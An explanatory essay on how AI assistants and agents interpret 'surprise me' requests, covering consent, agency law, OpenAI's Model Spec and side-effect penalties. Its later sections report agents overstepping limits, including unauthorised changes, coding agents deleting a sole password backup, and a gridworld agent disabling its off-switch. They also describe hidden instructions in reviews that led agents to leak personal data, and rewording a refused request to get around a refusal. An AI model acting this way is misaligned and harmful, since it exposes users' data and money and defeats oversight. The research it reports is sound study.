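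Uncertainty about taste can still lead to disappointment. In the snack-box study by Li and Buechel, some people rated their box before opening it, giving mystery boxes an average of 4.09 and boxes with known contents 3.43. After opening, mystery boxes averaged 3.80 and the others 4.11, although the snacks were the same. Li and Buechel attribute this to wishful thinking while people wait. If they are right, an assistant that promises the cook something amazing makes its task harder.

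A dull surprise carries a similar risk, as Schumacher and colleagues found with surprise labels, so an assistant shouldn't announce a surprise and then deliver the usual thing with a small addition. The harm from a label also varied with people's need for cognitive closure, roughly their discomfort with leaving a question open.

Mystery boxes differ from an AI's surprises in that their worst outcome is limited, but they are often harder to reject. Li and Buechel's boxes held a selection from 20 well-known snacks, so the worst outcome was a snack the buyer didn't care for. A chatbot's suggestions have no such limit, and its user can't assume that someone has already checked their quality. However, the cook can simply turn down a suggestion and ask for another, whereas a customer who opens a disappointing box has already bought it. The traveller is more like the customer.

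### Gifts nobody asked for

People who choose surprises for others tend to overestimate how much they will be appreciated. *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies in which people appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they hadn't, while givers expected them to appreciate both equally. Stanford GSB's *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* (2011) describes one of these studies, in which recipients made an Amazon wish list of ten products costing $20 to $30. Some givers chose a gift from the list, and others chose their own at a similar price. Recipients preferred the gifts from the list and even found them more thoughtful and personal.

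Harvard has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. It would be unwise to rely on these studies alone, but other researchers have reported similar misjudgements. Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015) cite a study by Baskin and colleagues in which givers cared more about how desirable a gift was, while recipients preferred gifts that were easier to use.

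An assistant should still surprise people who ask to be surprised. If a cook says "surprise me" and the assistant suggests her usual lasagne, it has ignored her request. The gift studies apply better to everything else she asked for. If she wants a surprising pasta dish for four that takes half an hour, the assistant shouldn't assume that a three-hour risotto will impress her more. The studies also apply to surprises that nobody requested. A site owner who asked only for a working contact form may not want animated snow on his home page.

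Part of the effect may not carry over to AI. Givers hope that an unrequested present will show how well they know someone, but a chatbot's user may not read its suggestions that way. The British Psychological Society reports that Gino and Flynn advise recipients to ask for one particular thing instead of writing a long wish list. That advice is hard to apply to AI because it doesn't help someone like the user in Xie and Qi's interviews who stared at the search box with no idea what to type.

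## Which limits remain after the user asks for surprise?

A cook types "surprise me" into a chatbot that knows about her peanut allergy. A recipe for satay would be unexpected, but nobody would defend it as an answer. It is harder to say why her allergy still counts when her habit of eating pasta no longer does. The argument has three premises:

1. By asking for a surprise, the user gives up the typical answer.
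2. Her request is no evidence that she has given up her other needs.
3. An assistant should set a need aside only if it has evidence that the user has done so.

When a user asks for surprise, the assistant should vary only what she left open. Her needs, her budget, safety, truth and other people's interests still limit its choices, except where her request lifts those limits.

The cook has clearly given up any claim to the typical answer, but she may not want an unusual one. Some people who ask for a surprise only want someone else to decide.

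Some of a user's needs are more likely than others to still apply when she asks for a surprise. Of a thousand cooks with a peanut allergy who ask for a surprising dinner, probably none hopes for peanuts. Of a thousand who dislike mushrooms, a few dozen might be glad to discover a mushroom dish they enjoy. Of a thousand who have eaten pasta all month, many are asking because they are tired of it. These numbers are guesses, but the order of the three cases is hard to doubt.

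An assistant can't always tell a need from a habit. A cook who has never asked for a pork recipe may avoid pork for religious reasons, or may simply never have thought of it, and her chat history would look the same either way. How much evidence the assistant needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. She can say no to roast pork, but if the assistant suggests a pie without mentioning the lard in the pastry, she may eat something she would never have agreed to.

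The assistant can respect everything it knows about the cook and still offer her more than a slightly odd version of what she already likes. A ban on peanuts rules out satay and many other dishes, but the remaining ones don't have to be familiar. She could get rice porridge, pickled plums and a fried egg.

She can also widen the range by adding "and forget what I told you about mushrooms". This answers only part of the complaint, because she has to think of a limit before she can lift it. Someone convinced that she hates mushrooms is unlikely to ask for them, even if one good dish would change her mind. A chatbot can easily get around this by suggesting a dish within her limits and mentioning that it knows a stranger one with mushrooms. An assistant that acts without checking can't offer her that choice, so its surprises will probably be tamer.

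### What goes without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and use that assumption to work out what she means. In one of his examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that she thinks the garage may be open, though she doesn't say so.

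Grice applied the same idea to people working together. In his examples, someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect her helper to pass the salt, and someone who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick one made of rubber. A rubber spoon would surprise her, but it would still be a poor response to "surprise me" because she is trying to make a cake.

Grice also expected speakers to give as much information as their purpose requires. If the cook wanted the chatbot to disregard her allergy, that would be the most important thing to tell it, so the chatbot can infer from her silence that she doesn't. A speaker can cancel this kind of inference with a few words, such as "I don't mind mushrooms this time", and can widen the range of acceptable surprises in the same way.

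The comparison with Grice is limited because, on his account, a speaker implies only what she means her listener to recognise. The cook probably wasn't thinking about peanuts, but her allergy counts whatever she meant, because peanuts would make her ill. A speaker also can't cancel other people's interests. A site owner who writes "add something unexpected, and never mind my visitors" has made his own attitude clear, but the addition could still harm the visitors.

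### A reasonable reading

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act for others under instructions that can't cover everything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control.

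Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, gives the agent authority to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. If the agent knows what she means by a phrase, he can rely on that meaning. Otherwise, he should read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and any circumstances he has notice of.

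In the casebook's example, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. The casebook also describes an antique dealer who employs a buyer. A user who asks for a surprise is more like this dealer, because the buyer has some choice about what to bring back. The dealer might not foresee a walnut barometer, but he could fairly complain about a horse, because it isn't an antique.

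The rule suits the cook's request well. If she always says "surprise me" when she wants fish, the chatbot should suggest fish, even if most people would mean something else. An allergy in her saved notes counts because the chatbot has notice of it. The agent's understanding also has to be reasonable when he decides how to act. So if the cook asks for a surprise and then adds that her vegetarian sister is coming, the chatbot should take this into account.

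Agency law helps less with choosing the surprise itself. An agent who wants to stay within his authority will usually do what principals typically want, which in the cook's case means lasagne. The law also deals mainly with acts that have legal consequences for the principal. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether terms on packages of shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered the shingles and opened the packages. A recipe suggestion doesn't bind the cook to anything. A legal agent is also a person who has agreed to act and owes the principal loyalty. A chatbot isn't a person, so the rule is better treated as a model of good interpretation than as law that applies to it.

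### How far permission reaches

Philosophers face a similar problem with consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house and asks whether the friend may also bring her partner or her dog. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that the answer depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. He rejects the view that it depends on what the host privately intended to permit, and the view that the guest must also have understood that intention.

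To show the trouble with private intentions, Woodard imagines telling a friend "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The friend has a Labrador, but it seems clear that she may bring it. A request for surprise relies on the same point, because the cook can't have pictured the dish she is about to get. Defenders of private intentions could reply that the cook intended to allow a whole kind of dish. But she may never have decided whether that kind includes tripe, so the chatbot would still have to interpret her words.

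Under Dougherty's rule, the evidence a person already has must sufficiently support the reading that the consent covers the act, and so must the evidence she would have if she made the enquiries she ought to make. Woodard explains that how much support is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. By this standard, a chatbot should check the cook's saved notes before it answers. If she is cooking for guests, it should ask about their allergies, but it needn't ask whether she likes aubergine.

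Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty confuses whether someone has consented with whether others have checked properly. Suppose you ask Ichikawa if you can have some friends over in the back yard, and Ichikawa nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. On Dougherty's rule, you don't have permission, because your evidence leaves room for doubt. Ichikawa thinks you do have permission but would be careless not to check. This seems a better way to judge a chatbot too. If it suggests satay without opening the cook's notes, and she turns out to have no allergies, the suggestion was within her request, but the chatbot was still careless.

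Ichikawa also argues that the rule demands too much. Under it, where some patients are xenophobic, a doctor with a foreign degree would need evidence that each patient accepts such doctors, or the operation would count as assault. An assistant looking for surprises would have a similar problem with nearly every dish, because the best candidates are often ones the cook has never mentioned. Woodard similarly worries that people in real disputes would have to do a great deal of moral reasoning to find out what the consent covered. A workable rule is for the assistant to assume that ordinary ingredients are fine unless it has a particular reason for doubt.

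Consent is a better model for the website request than for the dinner request, because people consent to things that would otherwise wrong them. Suggesting soup for dinner doesn't wrong anyone, but an assistant that edited the owner's site without permission would wrong him, or at least its operator would.

### OpenAI's rules

The "Be creative" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages the assistant to take some risks and not always choose the most predictable option. In one example, a user needs a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day. The preferred answer offers three versions, one about the pastries, one about a gift for a mother and one that is a little cheeky, while a bad answer merely repeats the announcement. The three versions vary the angle, which the user left open, but keep the discount and the occasion. When the user asks to mention free shipping on orders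 over $80, the assistant adds it without losing the joke.

This section doesn't cover users who explicitly ask to be surprised, but OpenAI's wider system of authority levels suggests what such a request can change.

| Authority | Example | Does "surprise me" change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Tone and style | It can, because context is enough |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, no gratuitous insults | No, the user has to ask for that change explicitly |
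| Developer's instruction | A recipe app that sticks to cooking | No |
| Root or system rule | No instructions for making weapons | No |

OpenAI treats a request to talk like a realistic pirate as enough context to allow swearing, even if the user didn't mention it. Truthfulness is harder to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults of this kind "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, but "surprise me" alone isn't a request for insults.

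The blogger thezvi calls this system a "deontological chain of command" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, meaning it works by rules and ranks. The assistant may not break a higher-ranked rule to surprise the user, however delightful the surprise might be.

In a conversation, a person's later message replaces an earlier one only if it contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant what they said before. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. "Surprise me" doesn't contradict "I'm allergic to peanuts", so both apply.

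OpenAI also tells the assistant to respect the "letter and spirit" of instructions and to consider the intent and context behind them, including the likely preferences of third parties. Under "Avoid overstepping", the assistant should address what users imply without going beyond what they asked for. For example, if a user in a chat asks it to add type labels to code and it notices a possible bug, it should mention the bug but not fix it.

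An assistant doesn't overstep merely by including something the user didn't specify, because a request for surprise asks for that. But the site owner who wants one unexpected feature hasn't also asked for new prices or a tidier menu.

These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI has updated the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in December 2025 added principles for users under 18. Another, on August 18, 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither announcement mentions creativity or overstepping, but both mention small edits, so some of the rules' wording may have changed. The document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

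### The dinner

Suppose the cook's notes list a peanut allergy and a dislike of mushrooms, and she has never asked for a Georgian recipe.

The user's allergy still applies, and the chatbot has to consider more than peanuts. Many Georgian dishes contain walnuts, and many people who are allergic to peanuts also react to some tree nuts. The chatbot can ask her about walnuts or avoid the problem by choosing chakhokhbili, a stew of chicken, tomatoes and herbs that normally contains no nuts.

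The dislike is a weaker limit. The chatbot should leave mushrooms out by default, since she mentioned them and thousands of other ingredients are available. But she may have disliked only the tinned ones she ate at school, so if the chatbot knows an excellent mushroom dish, it can offer it as an extra and say what is in it. It should not hide mushrooms in the stew to prove her wrong.

She has never cooked Georgian food, which makes it one of the best places to look for a surprise rather than a limit on the choice. But she won't know what the stew should look like halfway through, and her supermarket may not stock blue fenugreek. The instructions should therefore be more conventional for an unusual dish than for a familiar one.

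If she writes "surprise me, and mushrooms are fine tonight", she has lifted that limit and the chatbot can use them. If she writes "peanuts are fine tonight", the chatbot should first ask what has changed, because a wrong guess could be fatal. She may have outgrown the allergy or be cooking for someone else.

### The website

The site owner has left open what to add and where to put it. He presumably still wants customers to find his prices, place orders and believe what they read. A small game on the page for broken links would fit his request, and so would a drawing that appears when someone types a secret word. Turning the returns policy into a limerick might be funnier, but customers need to know whether they can return what they bought.

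It isn't clear who is supposed to be surprised. If the owner wants to discover the feature himself, the assistant has a reason not to describe it in detail. If he wants to surprise his visitors, the assistant can tell him everything without spoiling the surprise. Even in the first case, it should tell him which files it changed and how to undo the changes, which it can do without revealing what the game is about.

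The owner's permission to edit the site covers his own interest in how it looks, but the visitors never agreed to be surprised. Rapidly flashing images would be unacceptable because they can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, and the owner can't accept that risk for them. A joke error message claiming that visitors' card details have leaked would also be unacceptable, because it would frighten them for his amusement.

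While adding the game, the assistant may also find that the contact form is broken. If it follows OpenAI's example about code, it will tell him about the form and wait for his approval before fixing it. OpenAI's separate rules on side effects and autonomy govern whether the game can go live before he has seen it.

### Surprising facts that are false

Made-up facts are among the easiest surprises to produce, because nobody has heard them before. A chatbot that tells the cook that carrots were illegal in medieval France will probably surprise her, but she asked for a fact. OpenAI allows its assistant to invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user can't reasonably expect them to be true. The same would apply to someone who wanted false answers for a pub quiz. But a person who asks for a surprising fact expects the truth, and much of the pleasure is in learning that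 something so odd is real.

An assistant can also mislead people without inventing anything, because false claims tend to be more surprising than true ones. Suppose that 95% of the food facts a model can recall are true. Suppose also that 5% of the true ones sound surprising, compared with 30% of the false ones. If the model picks at random from those that sound surprising, the chance that it picks a false one is

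(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%

In this illustration, choosing for surprise raises the share of false claims from 5% to 24%, which suggests that a model should check surprising facts more carefully than dull ones. It could surprise the cook with the true fact that bananas are botanically berries and strawberries aren't.

The same care applies to claims that accompany a surprise. A chatbot that suggests an unexpected recipe shouldn't invent a Tuscan grandmother as its source, or make up a cooking time for a cut of meat it has no information about.

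### A user in distress

Someone in distress may ask for a surprise in the same words as anyone else. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow to see the northern lights. In the preferred answer, the assistant acknowledges how energised the person feels, then suggests rest and a conversation with a mental-health professional or someone they trust, instead of looking for flights. Without the lack of sleep and the mention of universal truths, this would be a request for help with a spontaneous holiday.

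If a person writes that everyone would be better off without them and then asks the chatbot to surprise them, the chatbot should respond to the first statement. A joke or a strange fact could suggest that it hadn't noticed. OpenAI makes support for people at risk a root-level rule, so a user can't override it by asking for a surprise.

An assistant can also read too much into a bad mood. A cook who writes "awful day, surprise me" most likely wants a good dinner and perhaps a kind word. If the assistant answered with a list of crisis lines, it would ignore what she asked for and might make her day slightly worse.

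### A developer's restriction

Many people use a model through an app whose developer has given the model instructions. OpenAI describes a recipe app whose assistant declines to discuss sports news and offers to help with cooking instead. "Surprise me" doesn't change what the app is for, so a user who types it there should get an unusual recipe. In another example, a developer tells an algebra tutor not to give students the full solution. If a student asks for a surprise, the tutor can suggest an unexpected way to approach the problem but still can't give the full solution.

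The assistant shouldn't hide a restriction that affects the reply. In OpenAI's example, a developer permits only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant says it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. Likewise, if someone asks the recipe app for a surprising football story, it can say it only helps with food and perhaps suggest something to eat during the match.

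OpenAI gives developers this much latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. That reason is less convincing for the algebra student, who may be using the tutor because a school chose it. The restriction still seems reasonable there, and a better reason for it is that the student is supposed to be learning algebra.

### The phrase as cover

People may use "surprise me" to get material that a model would refuse to provide if asked directly. For example, someone who was refused a drug recipe might ask for "a surprising kitchen chemistry project" and add details that point to the same drug. OpenAI treats disguised disallowed content, such as text that is encoded or written backwards, as equivalent to the content itself. Vague wording shouldn't get around a refusal either. If anything, it makes the assistant more responsible for the result, because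 the assistant chooses it.

A refusal can still be interesting. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to mail someone anthrax and wants the answer in iambic pentameter. The assistant declines in the verse form the user chose.

Most people who ask for a surprising chemistry project don't want anything dangerous. OpenAI wants its assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about someone's intent just to decide whether to refuse. The request leaves the choice of project open, so a safe one fully answers it. The assistant can suggest making a red cabbage dye that changes colour when mixed with vinegar or baking soda.

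### When to ask

OpenAI wants the assistant to look for the answer in the context first, then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, the assistant should ask whether it should be romantic or funny, because a generic card is of little use. But if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption so the user can correct it.

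A cook who will read the recipe before she starts is more like the second user. She knows her own allergies and can turn the dish down, so the chatbot can usually suggest one without asking first and point out any ingredient she might overlook, such as the anchovies in Worcestershire sauce. Asking is worthwhile when she is cooking for guests, whose allergies she may not have thought about, or when the assistant itself will act on the answer, as the traveller's agent does with her budget.

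Asking about limits usually spoils a surprise less than asking about content. When the chatbot asks the cook whether there is anything she can't eat, she tells it something she already knows and learns almost nothing about the dish. When it asks whether she would like something Georgian, it gives away part of its plan. Suppose she can imagine 200 unusual dishes, all equally likely, and five of them are Georgian. Before the question, each dish has a surprisal of about 7.6 bits. If she says yes, each Georgian dish has a probability of 20%, and its surprisal falls to about 2.3 bits.

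A question about limits can give the surprise away if it is too specific. If the chatbot asks the cook "Do you eat squid?", she will expect squid. It can instead ask an open question, or go through the same list of common allergens every time, so that she learns nothing about tonight's dish.

The chatbot can also ask how strange the dish may be. If the cook answers "as strange as you like", she has allowed a wider range of dishes without having to think of mushrooms, and she still doesn't know what is coming. Her answer doesn't permit peanuts, because agreeing to a strange dish isn't agreeing to one that could trigger her allergy.

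Each question also makes more work for the user, which is especially annoying if she asked for a surprise because she was tired of deciding. OpenAI suggests starting on the task while asking, where possible. The chatbot can offer the stew straight away, ask in the same message whether any guests have allergies, and save the answer for next time. When no one is there to answer, for example because a program will use the reply directly, the assistant has to guess, and it should choose a surprise that would do little harm if wrong.

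## What may an agent do in the name of surprise?

A cook who dislikes a suggestion loses only a few seconds, because she reads it before anything happens. But an agent can spend money, send messages, delete files or publish a page before its user knows what it chose. *AURA-Eval* (2026) explains that the same request to an agent can be reasonable in one situation and unsafe in another, depending on whom the action affects, what it leads to and whether anyone can still step in.

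Small risks add up when an agent takes many actions. Booking a weekend away might take ten, from searching for flights to paying for a hotel. If each had a 2% chance of doing something the traveller didn't want, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A traveller who asked for Porto would notice a ticket to Porto Alegre, which is in Brazil. If she asked for a surprise, she can't tell that the agent has booked the wrong city, because she doesn't know which city it meant to book.

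### An agreed scope

OpenAI wants an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of what the agent may do on its own. This scope covers which parts of a task the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data shared) and when the agent has to stop and ask. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec doesn't let an agent go beyond its scope, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. An agent that needs a wider scope has to ask for it. Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

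One of OpenAI's examples is close to the traveller's case. A user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. In the preferred answer, the assistant reads back the plan and asks for corrections before booking anything. It says it will assume non-stop flights, and proposes a 24-hour deadline and a $4,000 limit, since the user gave no budget.

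Even within its scope, the agent should minimize side effects, particularly irreversible ones. OpenAI also wants it to avoid "bad surprises", which are unexpected, lasting, negative results of actions the user may not have meant to allow. Where possible, it should prefer actions it can undo to ones the user would have to undo. For example, if someone asks for a tidier inbox, the agent should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

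### Does "surprise me" widen the scope?

The traveller who asks to be surprised lets the agent choose the destination, which it would otherwise have to ask about. She hasn't said how much money it may spend or whom it may write to. Her silence on these doesn't count as permission, just as silence about the cook's allergy didn't.

Approving the destination would spoil the surprise, so the agent has to get her approval for things that don't reveal it, such as the total price and the departure time.

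The traveller can share an understanding of a trip with the agent without knowing its destination. Under the London plan, she agrees to a range of flights and hotels, and the agent chooses within it. She can also agree to a wider range that leaves the destination open.

She could also write "spend whatever you like and don't ask me anything". OpenAI puts its rules on scope and side effects at the root level, where users can't switch them off, but a user can agree to a very large scope. Even then, the agent would have to avoid side effects that weren't necessary for the trip. It could perhaps book an expensive hotel, but it couldn't cancel her gym membership to pay for it.

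A person who asks to be surprised welcomes unexpectedness, but not the other things that make a surprise bad. A traveller who lets an agent choose her destination may be disappointed if it rains all weekend in Gdańsk, but she accepted that risk. She had no reason to think she was also allowing the agent to spend her rent on a suite, which would have lasting consequences.

For the site owner, the assistant's permissions may depend on the product. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has switched on an option that applies code changes automatically, so the assistant can edit the file without asking. That option doesn't clearly cover showing the result to visitors, so the assistant should save a copy of the site and build its hidden game on a private preview. If the owner wants to come across the game himself, the assistant can ask to publish one small addition without describing it, and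 promise a simple way to remove it. If he has already told it to publish without checking, it can publish a harmless game.

Asking the user too many questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to approving everything. A user is likely to think more carefully about one question covering everything the agent may do than about ten questions covering parts of it.

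### A penalty for lost options

Researchers studied side effects before language models could make bookings. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned that rewarding an agent for only one aspect of a situation "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment" (quoted in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency*, 2019). The agent might then cause major disruption for a tiny gain. If the traveller's agent were rewarded only for surprising her, it would have no reason to protect her savings.

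Nobody can list every bad side effect in advance, so researchers looked for a general measure. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It compares the situations the agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about from a baseline, such as the world in which it did nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole, and it is penalized for each one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, doesn't account for the size of the damage. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back, so breaking a second adds no penalty.

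Turner and colleagues generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. Their measure looks at how well the agent could still achieve various other goals. In a simplified form, the score of an action a is

score(a) = R(a) − λ · (1/n) · Σ_i |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

where R(a) is the reward for the task itself and n is the number of other goals. Q_i(a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking the action, and Q_i(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. The weight λ sets how much a change in these abilities matters.

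Suppose the traveller's agent has two other goals, a visit to her sister next month and a new laptop, and could achieve each to a level of 10 if it did nothing. It is choosing between a refundable trip and a slightly better, non-refundable one that would use up most of her money. The weight is 0.5.

| Trip | Reward | Abilities afterwards | Average change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 5 | 9 and 9 | 1 | 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 |
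| Non-refundable | 6 | 2 and 5 | 6.5 | 6 − 0.5 × 6.5 = 2.75 |

The refundable trip wins, although its reward is lower.

The result depends on the weight. The original formula divides the summed change by the total ability after doing nothing, which is 20 here, instead of by the number of goals. With that scaling and a weight of 0.5, the refundable trip would score 4.95 and the non-refundable trip 5.675, so the agent would choose the latter. It would choose the refundable trip only if the weight were above about 1.8, and a weight of 5 would give the same scores as the table. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful.

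The formula has no term for how unusual an action is. A refundable night in a converted lighthouse gets the same penalty as one in a chain hotel if both leave the same options open. A non-refundable week at the resort where the traveller goes every summer could lose as many points as the non-refundable trip in the table. An agent that follows this rule can choose any trip, however strange, so long as the traveller can still do other things afterwards.

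Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. In others, it had to avoid bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. The other goals were random, so they contained no information about crates or people, yet as few as five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner. An agent with no penalty pushed it there.

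### What the penalty misses

An action can be harmful without closing any options. Suppose the agent tells the traveller's colleagues that she is going on a mystery weekend because she can't stand them any more. She can still visit her sister and buy a laptop, so both abilities stay at 10 and the penalty is zero. Adding a goal such as "stay on good terms with colleagues" would help, but someone would have to think of it in advance, which the method was meant to avoid.

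The penalty also applies to gains. If the hotel gives the traveller a voucher that makes next month's visit easier, raising that ability from 10 to 14, the agent loses as many points as if the ability had fallen to 6. This makes little sense for a voucher, but Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its off-switch. In their test, the version that penalised only losses did disable the off-switch.

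Deadlines cause a subtler problem. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is never penalized for doing nothing. Suppose the agent books the refundable trip on Monday, with free cancellation until Thursday. The penalty on Monday is small because the agent could still cancel. On Thursday it does nothing, the deadline passes, and the money is lost without a further penalty. The version of the method that simulated only one step ahead failed the off-switch test because of a similar delay. Simulating several steps ahead fixed that, and would catch the deadline too if the simulation ran past Thursday.

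The method also measures what the agent can achieve, which isn't always what the traveller or anyone else can achieve. If the agent books a small hotel's last family room for one person, the method doesn't count the loss to the family that needed it.

Estimating these abilities for a real person's life would be far harder than on a grid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to large, random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. There, preserving the ability to achieve a single random goal led the agent to avoid many side effects with a modest loss in task performance. These worlds are still far simpler than the one an agent acts in when it can use someone's credit card.

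Developers can apply the idea without doing the arithmetic. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this research to agents that call tools, and mentions a system called POLAR that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. For a booking agent, such a rule would mean not buying non-refundable tickets without asking. It would have caught both the expensive trip and the message to the colleagues, which the agent can't unsend.

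### Side effects in recent agents

Agents built on language models still sometimes do more than their users asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change a model made against a list of changes its user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the model made at least one change that wasn't on the list, and about half of these runs affected someone outside the organisation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models have come out since.

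The problem was worst when the request was ambiguous. In one task, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, and two emails fit. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs they acted without asking. A policy of confirming before making changes, tested on three models, cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% but also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

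These figures don't apply directly to "surprise me". The person who wants Alice's email has a particular email in mind, so a guess is a mistake, but the traveller has no city in mind and has asked the agent to guess. Under the benchmark's rule for ambiguous requests, booking anything before asking her a question would count as a violation, even if she enjoyed the trip. The benchmark is more relevant to what she didn't leave open, such as who else hears about her plans. On the tasks that weren't ambiguous, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change.

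An agent can also go too far when it edits files. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the backup.

Qu and colleagues ran each task with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. In the paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped with the statement but did so in 17.1% of them without it. The product mattered at least as much as the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another.

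The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks where a careless agent could overstep. The comparison is still useful for the site owner, who does better to say briefly what the assistant may touch than to hope it will work this out. An instruction such as "Add something unexpected, but only in a new file, and don't change the checkout page" still leaves plenty of room for a surprise.

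*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), the test closest to the traveller's case, gave agents tasks such as booking flights and reserving tables on a simulated platform. Each agent had a fixed budget, a price above which it had to ask, and orders to buy no extras and share only the personal details the service needed. The best of 17 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models met all these conditions in 82% of cases, and the worst in 2%. The more reliable models asked fewer unnecessary questions, which suggests that an agent can be careful without constantly interrupting the user. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time without asking any unnecessary questions, but each booking had one correct answer, which made the task easier than the traveller's.

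Intrusive forms and planted reviews caused more trouble than sponsored listings or countdown timers. When a booking form added two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the agent gave away an unnecessary detail in 58% of cases, up from 2.4%. Some reviews contained hidden instructions telling AI assistants to pass on personal details, and the agent disclosed a detail in 41% of these attempts. An agent looking for an unusual place to stay may well end up on small, unfamiliar sites, where the traveller has less reason to trust the forms.

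### What people want to keep

Users can regret handing over a task even when the agent does it well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
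|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out, although the assignment had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become wary when an action is irreversible and someone else will see it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways, so the study can't separate these causes.

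Automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, is confusion about what a system did or why, even when it did the right thing. Delegation regret is a different kind of dissatisfaction, in which the user understands the action and thinks the agent did it competently, but wishes it had asked first. One student had told OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped the agent from sending it until a person had read it.

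That student's reaction suggests that people may regret an action they explicitly asked for, and this could apply to surprises too. The traveller could say "book it, don't tell me where" on Monday and be appalled on Tuesday that the agent has spent the money. The study is small, though, and none of the students had asked for a surprise. After each task, the researchers also asked them for its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints.

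Students also disliked discovering side effects by accident. In the scheduling task, eight of the 20 were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file to their folder. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the file. The schedule was useful, and one sentence mentioning the file would probably have prevented the complaint. An agent can keep the content of a surprise secret and still tell people what it has done to their computer or bank account.

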